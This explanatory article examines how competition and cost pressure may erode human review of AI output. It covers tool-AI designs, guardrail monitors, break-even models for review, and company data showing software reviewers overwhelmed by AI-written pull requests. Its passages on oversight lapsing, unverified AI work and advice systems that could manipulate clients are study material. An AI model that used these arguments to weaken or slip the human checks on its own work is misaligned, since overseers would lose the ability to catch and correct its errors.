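# Competitive and economic pressure to reduce human review as AI output grows

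## Human review of AI output and the tool designs that rely on it

Human review of AI output means that a person examines what an AI system has produced and can change or reject it, before it takes effect or soon afterwards. The output may be code, a draft contract, the reading of a medical scan or a recommendation to refuse a loan. Companies promise in their AI policies that a person reviews every output before it reaches a customer, as the World Economic Forum notes in *The oversight paradox* (2026). European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

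The usual phrase for human review of AI output, "human in the loop", is used loosely. Axios (2025), in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, found technology companies using it for a person who types instructions, a person who takes over at set moments, and a person who audits finished work. OpenAI's Operator, a program that ran errands online, was an example of the second use because it handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details. Typing an instruction is not review, since the person has not yet seen any output.

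### What a reviewer does

A code reviewer reads the lines that a change adds and removes, checks whether they do what the change is meant to do, and looks for security holes and side effects elsewhere in the program. The software engineer Osmani (2026) describes in *Agentic Code Review* how AI changed this job. When a colleague wrote the code, the reviewer checked reasoning that the colleague could explain. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, usually leaves no record of its reasoning once the code is done, so the reviewer has to reconstruct the purpose of the change. Osmani quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code".

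Much of the difficulty in reviewing a drafted document is noticing what it leaves out. A lawyer can check each clause of an AI-drafted contract against the client's instructions, but spotting a missing clause takes a feel for contracts that comes from drafting them. The World Economic Forum article argues that lawyers who only review may lose that feel.

A recommended decision can be as short as a score or a "yes", so the reviewer must examine the underlying case to check it. According to the same article, European data protection regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority to overrule the recommendation and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data, and they do not accept a token review.

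### Coverage and depth

When review hours are fixed, a team can increase coverage, the share of outputs that get any human review, only by reducing depth, how thoroughly a reviewer examines each of those outputs. For example, if a team receives 100 AI-written changes a day and five members each spend four hours a day on review, it has 20 hours for all of them. If a careful reading takes half an hour, the team can read 40 changes carefully, for 40% coverage, or spend twelve minutes on each change, for 100% coverage. A company that tracks only coverage can keep it at 100% while the time spent on each change shrinks.

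The team could organise its day in any of these ways:

| Arrangement | What happens to the 100 changes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full checking | A person reviews every change before it takes effect | 100% |
| Sampling | People review 40 drawn at random; the other 60 pass unread | 40% |
| Risk-based review | A rule or model scores all 100; people review the 40 that score as riskiest | 40% |
| AI-assisted review | An AI points out problems in each change; a person still decides on each | 100% |
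| Automated review | An AI or another program accepts or rejects each change; no person looks | 0% |

Suppose that five of the 100 changes are faulty and that a careful reading finds every fault. A random sample of 40 will contain two of the five on average. The other three get through, but from two faults in 40 the team can estimate that about five of the 100 changes are faulty. Risk-based review catches more of the faults if the scores are accurate. If four of the five faulty changes are among the 40 with the highest risk scores, only one gets through. But nobody reads the low-scored changes, so the team may never notice a kind of fault that its scoring misses.

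Averages are less reassuring for severe errors, which are rare faulty outputs whose harm is large and hard to undo. If one change in a thousand has a severe error, the team gets one about every ten working days. When the team reviews a random 40% of changes, each severe error has a 60% chance of going unread.

In practice, teams mix these arrangements. Osmani would give a configuration change an automatic check and a glance, but would give a change to payment code a full set of tests, two different AI reviewers, a security pass and review by a human who owns that system. On his own projects, AI tools sort incoming changes by risk. He spends a few minutes confirming the ones that look safe, reads the dangerous ones carefully and makes the merge decisions himself. This keeps coverage high and matches the depth of review to the risk. If he let the software merge whatever it approved, it could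 also run as automated review.

### How a pull request moves from writing to merging

Much of the evidence on review comes from software, where the tools record who looked at what. A pull request, which Meta calls a diff, is a proposed change to the code in a shared repository. A colleague normally reviews the change before it goes in.

The author, a person or an AI agent, writes the change on a separate copy of the code and opens a pull request, which displays the altered lines beside a short description. Automatic tests usually run immediately. On GitHub, a widely used host for shared code, a project can name owners for parts of its code, and the site asks the owners of the affected parts to review the change. GitHub's *About pull request reviews* lists three possible outcomes: a comment without a verdict, an approval, or a request for changes that the author must address before merging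 the work into the shared code. If the author substantially alters an approved change, the reviewer can dismiss the earlier review, and the change then needs a new one, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*. A revert undoes a merged change.

GitHub lets repository administrators require a specific number of approvals from people with write or administrator permissions before code is merged. Without that requirement, an author with the right permissions can merge code that nobody else has read.

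Researchers work out review coverage from these records, using slightly different definitions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counts a merged pull request as reviewed if a human other than the author gave it at least one formal review within eight weeks of its submission. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one mid-sized software company for 28 months. It excluded bots, which produced about 38% of the review entries, and divided the human reviews into substantive ones, which include a written comment, and silent approvals, which do not.

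A silent approval counts towards coverage whether the reviewer spent an hour reading the change or didn't read it at all. Colleagues may also have discussed a change in person and left no record. For both reasons, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that coverage and comment counts may not reflect the depth of review. Reverts are also an imperfect sign of faulty code because they miss any defect that nobody went back to undo, so He and colleagues treat them as a coarse measure.

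### Three designs for tool AI

A tool AI only produces answers, drafts or proposals, and a person then decides whether to use them. The entry *Tool AI* on the discussion forum LessWrong credits the term to Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The Singularity Institute was a charity concerned with the dangers of artificial general intelligence, which it pictured as a computer far more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) criticised it for neglecting the difference between tools and agents.

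Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver takes it, changes the settings or ignores it. He illustrated the difference between a tool and an agent with two short programs. Both calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. The agent program then executes A, while the tool program displays A with its likely results and the alternatives.

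In Karnofsky's argument, the tool program is safe partly because it has no "execute" step. He also saw no reason to expect deception in what it displays, because neither of its steps is an instruction to maximise anything. A person must choose to act on the output before it has any effect, but Karnofsky did not specify how closely that person must check it. Few drivers, for example, check the route their navigation software suggests. He mentioned human review only for proposals to collect more data, and even there he expected programmers to drop particular steps of review once those steps had proved to work.

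Some commenters on Karnofsky's post doubted that human choice would remain an effective check. One pointed out that people might follow large, complicated plans without understanding them. Another, a system administrator, said that once a program answers a question reliably, administrators ordinarily give it the power to act with as little human input as possible.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that highly capable AI could consist of many services, each built for a bounded task, rather than a single artificial mind. Those tasks include developing further services. The safety comes partly from the bounds and partly from how developers train systems that give advice. If they optimise advice for the results it brings about, advice scores better when it is persuasive or plays down its own risks. Drexler proposed optimising instead for how good the result would be,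 assuming the client follows the advice. The score then doesn't depend on how likely the client is to agree, so manipulating the client doesn't raise it.

Drexler divided human involvement into participation, guidance and monitoring. People who participate work inside the process and may delay it, people who guide it set its objectives and assess its results, and people who monitor it watch for danger and step in. He considered participation optional in basic AI research, because people can guide and monitor the work from outside the research loop without slowing it. For applications that act on the world, however, he called human guidance typically essential to value and safety.

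Drexler's systems would ask people for advice when a model of human approval predicts concern and the verdict is uncertain, rather than have people check each output. He described this recourse as "cost-sensitive", and in the terms of the table above it is risk-based review. Other AI systems would criticise plans and help with monitoring. Where speed decides the outcome, as in missile guidance or financial trading, he expected people to hand control to AI. He expected senior decision makers to keep the choice among strategic options, although under time pressure they might scan the options and make a "quick, gut choice", which is full coverage at very little depth. He also warned that effective oversight would not be enough, since systems that give people what they think they want can still do great harm. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged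 that the abstract model still fitted well, though language models had developed in ways he had not anticipated.

Scientist AI, the system that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), relies least on a human reader. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the means to act. Scientist AI is meant to have no goals, and its only action is to report a probability. The training objective defines one correct probability for each question, so in the ideal case the system cannot pick an answer for its effect on the world. A real network would only approximate that ideal, which is one reason for a further layer of protection.

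The guardrail layer is a copy of Scientist AI that vets another AI's answers or proposed actions. It considers the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimates the probability that an output violates at least one of them, and blocks the output if the estimate exceeds a threshold. This review is automated, but the guardrail can refer ambiguous or high-risk cases to people, who also carry out the experiments that the system suggests. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and having other software execute each answer. They propose guardrails against this, but say that technical measures cannot suffice without law and regulation.

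None of these designs states that its safety depends on people checking every output. Karnofsky's comes closest, because its output takes effect only through a person's choice. If a script that accepts the top-scoring option replaces that person, the tool program does exactly what the agent program does. Company policies that promise a human reader for every output call for full checking more explicitly.

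### The forecast in three claims

Osmani observes that code review used to keep pace with code writing, without anyone having to plan for it, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Agents now write code faster than people can read it. Osmani concludes that people will no longer read every line and will instead sample, spot-check and audit. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend the argument to the whole economy. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, but human time limits how far the cost of verifying the result can fall. Firms under competitive pressure eventually find it privately rational to deploy unverified work.

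In its strongest form the forecast consists of three claims, each of which could turn out false:

1. Output grows faster than reviewing capacity. Capacity is the number of hours that reviewers have, multiplied by the number of outputs they can properly examine in an hour. More reviewers could raise it, and so could AI that makes each reviewer faster.
2. Organisations respond by cutting coverage or depth and not by slowing output. A company that held changes back until someone had read them properly would be a counterexample.
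3. A tool that was safe under full checking is then used without it. To establish this, one must show both that the tool's safety depended on the check and that people went on using the tool after the check had lapsed, with nothing equally strong in its place.

Review capacity can fall behind output without a steady fall in the share of output that is reviewed. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, which fits the claim about capacity. The public repositories in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* are evidence against a steady fall in coverage. Early in the study period, more than half of the pull requests from AI agents were merged without review. By February 2026 the share was roughly 12%, close to the figure of about 14% for pull requests that people wrote.

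## Theory: competition, cost and when checking stops paying

### The argument from competition

Suppose a task took five hours before AI, four to write and one to review. A firm that skipped the review could finish five tasks while a firm that reviewed its work finished four. Now AI cuts the writing to six minutes. The firm that reviews needs an hour and six minutes for each task, and in that time the firm that skips review finishes eleven. The review still takes an hour, but skipping it now gives a firm eleven times its rival's output, where before it gave 25% more.

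The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, explains this effect with Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. As engineers speed up one part of a process, the slowest remaining part takes up a larger share of the total time, so further improvements elsewhere achieve less. If a person overseeing a trading program accounts for half the time each decision takes, speeding up everything else can at most double the program's speed. High-frequency trading firms therefore cannot involve people in many decisions. Gwern notes that losses can then mount before anyone works out what went wrong.

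Reviewers may also contribute less as AI improves. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players let the program suggest moves and picked among them. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Chess has clear results, so players could see when human choices began to lose games. A company that reviews contracts or code gets slower and noisier feedback, so it could drop its reviewers too early or keep them too long.

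Gwern expects checking to decline in everyday use too, because people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. Most customers also want a result more than advice. Karnofsky's example of a safe tool was Google Maps, but in Gwern's view a driver who asks for a route would rather get to the destination without driving.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more capable than tools, because a system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which outside software to use will learn more efficiently. An agent can also match any tool by not acting. If this is right, a firm that insists on a tool gives up quality as well as speed. A firm that uses an agent could still have people review the finished work, because an agent can choose its own data without having the power to put its conclusions into effect. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may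 slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but maintains that "the pressure will always be there".

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) extends the argument from the single firm to the market. Rigorous safety procedures slow a firm down, which gives less scrupulous competitors an advantage, and even companies that want to take care end up following them. The paper uses a fictional scenario to describe how this could reinforce itself. Companies give AI more tasks with less supervision, rivals copy them to keep up, and business speeds up until people can no longer follow it. Human involvement then costs even more, so one firm's decision to drop review can make review more expensive for every other firm.

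They support the argument with industrial disasters. As imports gained ground, Ford set out to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months, and the car's fuel tank could explode in rear collisions. Boeing, hurrying to deliver an updated aircraft to compete with Airbus, tested a new control system inadequately, and two crashes killed 346 people. A Union Carbide subsidiary in Bhopal, India, neglected maintenance and staff training as profits fell, and a gas leak there killed thousands in 1984. These cases are good evidence that firms under pressure sometimes cut safety work, but they don't show how often it happens, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose them for ending in disaster.

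Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give reasons to expect the cost gap between people and AI to widen. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. Employers must also pay taxes and meet labour standards for human staff, but few such costs apply to AI. People who expect AI to take over a skill have less reason to learn it, so the supply of future reviewers could start shrinking before AI can replace them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that companies that keep strict human oversight would be at a significant disadvantage and might become uncompetitive.

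### The reply that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI without drastic new policy. They compare AI to electricity, whose benefits took decades to arrive because factory owners had to redesign their plants around it. They expect adoption to be slower still where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behaviour, such as criminal risk scoring, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

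Complex models fail in ways that testing misses. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

Slow adoption offers less protection in software development, where pull requests had already outgrown the pool of reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied.

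Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with the forecast about full checking. If a person must approve every AI action, they write, most of the benefit of automation disappears, so the reviewer either approves actions without really checking them or loses out to a less safe competitor. They regard universal approval as an extreme form of oversight and prefer other forms. Auditors can test a system before release and at intervals afterwards. Operators can monitor it and step in when it behaves unexpectedly. Engineers can limit its access, make its actions reversible, add circuit breakers that halt it at a set threshold, and have it refer uncertain cases to a person.

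Narayanan and Kapoor therefore disagree with Gwern and with Kulveit and colleagues about what replaces full checking. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, mainly because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business.

They also accept that firms have often competed by cutting safety, and cite American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats, mines and early aviation. In their account, firms did this because they could push the cost of accidents onto customers and workers, who found it hard to judge safety. This competition ended when regulation made the firms bear those costs.

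Their modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly had a strong safety culture, led in safety and did well in the market. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these outcomes. The sample is only three companies, however, and conditions favoured safety because crashes are public and regulators could take away a company's licence.

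Their counterexample is social media, where TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms. Researchers still dispute how much harm those algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act.

Much AI output lies between these two cases. When a payment system crashes, engineers can usually trace the fault to a particular change in the code. If a model wrongly refuses someone a loan, the applicant may never learn of the mistake, and the lender loses little. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about attribution, market forces should preserve review of payment code much better than review of loan refusals.

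### The break-even rule

Whether review is worth its cost depends on four quantities. Let c be the cost of reviewing one output, p the chance that the output contains an error, d the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and L the firm's loss from an error that gets through. Without review, the firm's expected loss on each output is p × L. With review, the firm pays c and still suffers from the errors that the reviewer misses, so its expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Review is the cheaper choice only if

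p × d × L > c

or, written as a threshold for the error rate, p > c ÷ (d × L).

Take a review that costs $20 and catches 60% of errors, and an uncaught error that costs the firm $2,000. The threshold is 20 ÷ (0.6 × 2,000), or 1.67%. Now suppose that the same error costs society $10,000 in total, of which $8,000 falls on customers or strangers who have no claim on the firm. Society's threshold is 20 ÷ (0.6 × 10,000), or 0.33%. The expected costs per output are as follows:

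| Error rate | Firm, no review | Firm, with review | Society, no review | Society, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $60 | $44 | $300 | $140 |
| 1% | $20 | $28 | $100 | $60 |
| 0.2% | $4 | $21.60 | $20 | $28 |

If a new model cuts the error rate from 3% to 1%, the firm saves money by ending review. Because the same calculation applies to every typical output, the share of outputs reviewed could fall from 100% to zero after a single upgrade, without anyone becoming careless.

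Society would still gain from review at the 1% error rate. Reviewing 100,000 outputs would cost $2 million and catch 600 errors, which would have cost the firm $1.2 million and society $6 million. A firm that counts only its own losses will review none of the outputs. At any error rate between 0.33% and 1.67%, review is worth its cost to society but not to the firm.

When the error rate is below 0.33%, ending review is the right decision for society as well. At a rate of 0.2%, the firm would spend $20 on each review to prevent an average of $12 of harm. The end of human review is therefore not in itself evidence of a market failure.

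Total harm can grow while the error rate falls. If the rate drops from 2% to 1% while output rises from 1,000 items a month to 3,000, the number of errors rises from 20 to 30. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) uses this point to answer the claim that oversight in name only is acceptable if AI makes fewer errors than people. Naito argues that where errors can do severe or irreversible harm, what matters is the absolute number of serious failures, which rises whenever volume grows faster than the error rate falls.

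### Depth, delay and uneven risk

A firm can also choose a cheaper, shallower review. Suppose a quick glance costs $5 and catches 20% of errors. With the same $2,000 loss, the careful review is the best choice when the error rate is above about 1.9%, the glance is best between 1.25% and 1.9%, and neither is worth its cost below 1.25%. As the AI improves, this firm would switch from careful reviews to glances before it stopped reviewing.

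The cost of review also includes delay. If holding an output back for review costs the firm $40 in lost business, c rises from $20 to $60 and the threshold goes from 1.67% to 5%. Competition from faster rivals raises the threshold by making delay more expensive, so the firm stops reviewing at error rates it would once have found unacceptable.

Few firms would apply one threshold to everything. An error in a change to payment code might cost $50,000, so a $20 review pays for itself at any error rate above 0.07%. A firm that follows the rule will therefore tend towards risk-based review.

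Automated checks can remove the case for human review even if they are far from perfect. Suppose 3% of outputs are faulty and an AI reviewer catches half of the faults at almost no cost. The error rate in what reaches the human reviewer is then 1.5%, below the 1.67% threshold. The case for human review may be weaker still, because the remaining faults are likely to be the hardest to spot, and the human reviewer may catch fewer than 60% of them.

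The rule is much older than generative AI. The quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming gave manufacturers a version for incoming parts in *Out of the Crisis*. The factory divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of letting a defective one into production, then compares the result with the share of parts that are defective. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a guide for manufacturers, calls this an all-or-none rule because, under certain conditions, inspecting either every part or none costs least. If inspection catches every defect, the threshold in the example above is $20 ÷ $2,000, or 1%.

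Deming's rule also assumes a stable process, which the factory monitors continuously with control charts. The error rate of AI output often changes as firms switch models and staff ask for new kinds of work, and a firm that reads none of the output may not notice. The break-even rule leaves out this benefit of review. Even when reading an output costs more than the errors it catches would, reading a sample can be worthwhile because it lets the firm estimate its error rate.

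### The model of Catalini, Hui and Wu

Catalini and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. In their model, the cost to automate a task is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge, so it falls as either grows. Firms automate a task once this cost is lower than the wage of a person who could do it.

The cost to verify the result is

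expert's wage × feedback time ÷ expert's experience

Feedback time is how long it takes for the truth about an output to come out. It might be milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling, or years for an investment. Catalini and colleagues count it as a cost because whoever approves the output is responsible for it throughout that period. Firms verify when this cost is below their verification budget, the most they are willing to pay for assurance. The two comparisons divide all tasks into four zones:

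| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, but it does not help the experts who verify them. Catalini and colleagues expect verification to become more expensive, because junior staff gain experience by doing routine work, which AI takes over first. In the simplest version of the model, if automation halves the hours of routine work and no other practice replaces them, the long-run stock of experience also halves. At a constant wage, the cost of verification then doubles.

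Wages may not stay constant either, since the most experienced verifiers could raise their rates faster than they get faster at checking. Meanwhile, each correction an expert makes becomes training data, which lowers the cost of automating the next task.

In the core model, a firm automates a task even when it cannot afford to verify the output, because the decision depends only on whether AI is cheaper than human labour. The firm collects the savings immediately and bets that the failures it has to pay for will cost less than verification would. Others bear the remaining losses. The bet can look good for a long time, because faulty output may pass its tests and meet its targets until the feedback time has run out. Catalini and colleagues' examples include code that works but hides a vulnerability deep in its dependencies, and an investment fund whose steady returns conceal a growing risk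 of collapse.

They calculate the resulting harm by multiplying the amount of AI labour by the share that nobody verifies and by how far the AI has drifted from what people intended. Suppose that reviewers can verify 40 of every 100 units of AI work and that the drift is 5%. The harm is 100 × 0.6 × 0.05, or 3 units. If AI work doubles to 200 units and the reviewers can still verify only 40, the harm is 200 × 0.8 × 0.05, or 8 units, which is more than two and a half times as much.

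The core model partly assumes the preference for deployment over delay, since the firm ignores what faulty output might cost it when deciding to automate. Catalini and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension where the firm sets its verification budget by weighing the expense against its own liability. The budget rises with liability, collapsing if firms face almost none, and falls as the AI becomes better aligned. It also rises with the number of agents, because more agents mean more exposure, so growth in volume alone gives a firm a reason to spend more on checking. Even so, they conclude that "rationing and sampling is inevitable", because firms can add agents by buying computing power but cannot add experienced people at the same rate.

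Even a firm that wanted to verify would face two further problems. Verification produces tools and knowledge that benefit others, so each firm has a reason to leave the work to someone else. A firm may also turn to AI reviewers, which are cheap but can miss the same kinds of errors as the AI whose work they check. Measured verification would then rise while undetected errors accumulate. Catalini and colleagues assume that the errors of two AI systems overlap heavily, but the degree of overlap is an empirical question.

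They propose several ways to close the gap. Better monitoring tools could condense an AI's behaviour into signals that an expert can read quickly, and tamper-evident logs could show which model and data produced a result. Simulated practice could replace the routine work that junior staff used to learn from. Developers could design systems that fall back on safe behaviour when nobody is checking. Strict liability, compulsory insurance and audit requirements would give firms a reason to pay for these measures.

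They also propose a cap on deployment that would tighten as the verified share fell. If society would accept at most 3 units of harm, the firm in the example could run 100 units of AI work with 40% verified, but only 75 with 20% verified.

### Firms and institutions that limit output

*Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity* (Montes de Oca, 2026) reaches a different result because it assumes that people must review what AI writes. In this model, a software team's output rises with its headcount and its use of AI, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that AI systems process. But review uses up more of this gain as each engineer has more AI output to read. With the model's illustrative numbers, production peaks at 50 million tokens per engineer per month. Beyond that point, using more AI reduces the amount of software the team finishes, so the firm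 should limit its use even if tokens were free.

The difference from Catalini and colleagues is whether unreviewed work has any value to the firm. If customers, the law or the firm's own standards make it worthless, review is a bottleneck in production and the firm has a strong reason to limit its use of AI. But a firm that can sell unreviewed work can remove the bottleneck by ending review.

Naito studies institutions that cannot choose how much work arrives, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. Review there remains meaningful only while reviewers have enough hours to give each submission the time it needs. Hiring adds capacity at a roughly steady pace, but the workload can grow by a percentage each year, so it eventually exceeds capacity. If it grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers keeps up for only 2.6 years. Naito therefore recommends limiting submissions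 rather than reviewing each one less thoroughly.

Some institutions already limit submissions instead of cutting review. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers, began limiting each submitter to two submissions a month. But a preprint server has less to fear from competition than a software company, which might lose customers to a rival if it slowed its releases.

### Liability, insurance and reputation

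If courts made the firm in the worked example pay the full $10,000 for each error, its threshold would fall from 1.67% to 0.33%, the same as society's. But a victim has to notice the error, trace it to the firm and prove the case. If only one victim in five succeeds, the firm's expected loss falls back to $2,000 per error.

Liability also works poorly for severe errors, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose that one error in a thousand causes $5 million of damage on top of the usual $2,000. This raises the average loss per error to $7,000 and lowers the threshold to about 0.5%. A start-up with only $1 million to lose would count an average loss of $3,000, and would stop reviewing once the error rate fell below about 1.1%, even if its managers knew about the danger.

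Insurance can encourage or discourage review, depending on how the insurer sets the premium. At a 3% error rate, the expected loss in the original example is $60 for an unreviewed output and $24 for a reviewed one. If the premium reflects this difference, the firm gets a $36 discount for reviewing. Review costs $20, so the firm keeps doing it. If the insurer can't tell whether anyone read the output and charges the same premium either way, the firm saves $20 by skipping review. Insurance therefore supports review only if the insurer can verify it, and a log of approvals may not be enough, since a reviewer can approve an output without comment in a second. Catalini and colleagues expect companies with large reserves and good verification data to start selling guaranteed results, which in effect include insurance with the work.

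A careful firm can gain business through its reputation when customers can link a failure to its source, as with a self-driving car. But if customers cannot tell reviewed work from unreviewed work, they have no reason to pay extra for review, and the cheaper product drives out the better one. Catalini and colleagues expect this to happen in markets for AI labour unless something forces firms to bear the cost of their failures. A legal duty to review every item would stop firms from choosing how many items to review, but they could still save money by making each review shorter.

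### Evidence that would count against the theory

The argument from competition would be much weaker if careful firms kept their market share against faster rivals in fields where harm is hard to trace. Waymo's success does not show this, because crashes are easy to trace. If government offices, which have no competitors, cut review as quickly as companies do, workload or trust in the tools would explain the cuts better than competition does.

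More specifically, the break-even rule predicts that firms will drop review first where errors cost little, make reviews shallower before skipping them where a quick look is worth its cost, and make their cuts after the AI has improved. If a company instead cut review equally for payment code and page layouts, or cut it while its error rate was rising, that would look more like the result of overloaded reviewers than of a calculation about costs.

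The model of Catalini and colleagues can be tested by looking at what a company does when it runs out of reviewers. A growing queue of finished work or rationed use of AI would fit Montes de Oca's assumption, while a rise in the share of work that nobody reads would fit the prediction of Catalini and colleagues. The share of agent pull requests that go unreviewed in public repositories has been falling, which counts against their prediction, although many of those projects give their software away and so face little pressure on price.

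All of these arguments also depend on human review remaining expensive. If AI assistance cut the cost of a review from $20 to $5 and the reviewer still caught 60% of errors, the firm's threshold would fall from 1.67% to 0.42%. Review would again pay at an error rate of 1%, where the firm previously had good reason to stop. The saving would shrink or disappear if reviewers who relied on the AI's comments caught fewer errors themselves.

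## Measurements inside software companies

When AI writes more code than a company's reviewers can read, finished changes either wait in a queue or go out without human review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a queue built up during 2025, and by early 2026 much of the code was bypassing human reviewers. Two Harvard economists studied 655 firms and found mainly queues. A third study, of more than 100,000 developers, measured how much of the extra code ended up in released software.

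### One company with a target to double its output

The company sells an online customer-support platform to other businesses. It has several hundred engineers and puts no limit on their use of commercial AI coding tools. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to double their productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

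The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this growth came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using an AI tool, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Comparing users directly with non-users would have been misleading because early adopters were already far more productive. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and other statistical methods give smaller estimates.

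The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so reviewers had longer changes to read as well as more of them. The growth also suggests that engineers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pull requests to meet the target.

The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. Silent approvals stayed at around half of all pull requests, yet the number that a typical reviewer gave each month roughly doubled. The table shows how both can be true. It scales the company down to 100 pull requests and ten reviewers at the start, and applies the reported shares and growth rates:

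| | Before | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |
| With a commented human review | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| With silent approval only | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| Reviewers | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times |

Silent approvals grew almost as fast as pull requests, so their share hardly changed. But silent approvals per reviewer nearly doubled, from five (50 among ten reviewers) to almost ten (146 among 15). Commented reviews per reviewer rose only from 3.9 to 4.3. In the company's actual records, the median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout.

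These numbers suggest that each reviewer had time for a roughly fixed number of detailed reviews and approved the additional work without comment, though the numbers don't prove that reviewers read less closely.

Automated review grew much faster than human review. AI reviewers looked at about 19% of pull requests before the target and about 84% at the end. By then, 32% of pull requests had no human review, but at least half of those had an automated one, because only 16% of all pull requests lacked it. At most 16% were therefore merged with no review at all.

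He and colleagues tracked the time from first commit within which 90% of merged pull requests were finished. It rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours and then fell. For pull requests that received a commented human review, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall time fell because the company sent a smaller share of its code to reviewers who commented on it, not because it reviewed faster. Late in the period, it also began to let some changes through on AI review and automatic approval.

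This fits Catalini and colleagues' prediction that firms will deploy what they cannot verify better than it fits the model in which unreviewed work has no value. It is weaker evidence for the break-even rule, under which firms drop review first where errors do little harm, because He and colleagues did not report which kinds of code lost their reviewers. They did find that, among pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were as likely to get a human review as the others.

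The company's own metric could not capture any of this because it counted merged pull requests the same way regardless of who reviewed them. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes may be merged without human review.

### A longer queue at 655 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams' work. The data combine GitHub coding activity, tasks from the issue tracker Jira, calendars and records of AI use. They compared firms before and after they adopted AI tools, using firms that adopted later or not at all to estimate what would have happened without adoption. This method is reliable only if early adopters were not already changing differently from the other firms. Chen and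 Stratton consider that plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delay adoption by very different amounts at different firms.

The August 2026 version of Chen and Stratton's paper covered 718 firms up to March. Coding assistants, which suggest code while a developer works, had small effects. Agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the number of Jira issues that teams resolved, the paper's measure of finished work, did not increase significantly.

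In November they updated the study to cover 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives the new estimates of what changed after firms adopted agents:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
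| Labour spent on review (estimate) | +43.4% |
| Labour spent on coding (estimate) | −22.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | +13.7%, of borderline significance |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

In the August version, Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase in resolved issues of more than 12%, but their new estimate is above that. The new version adds five months of data and covers a different set of firms, and either change could explain the shift. This difference is a reason to treat the individual percentages as provisional.

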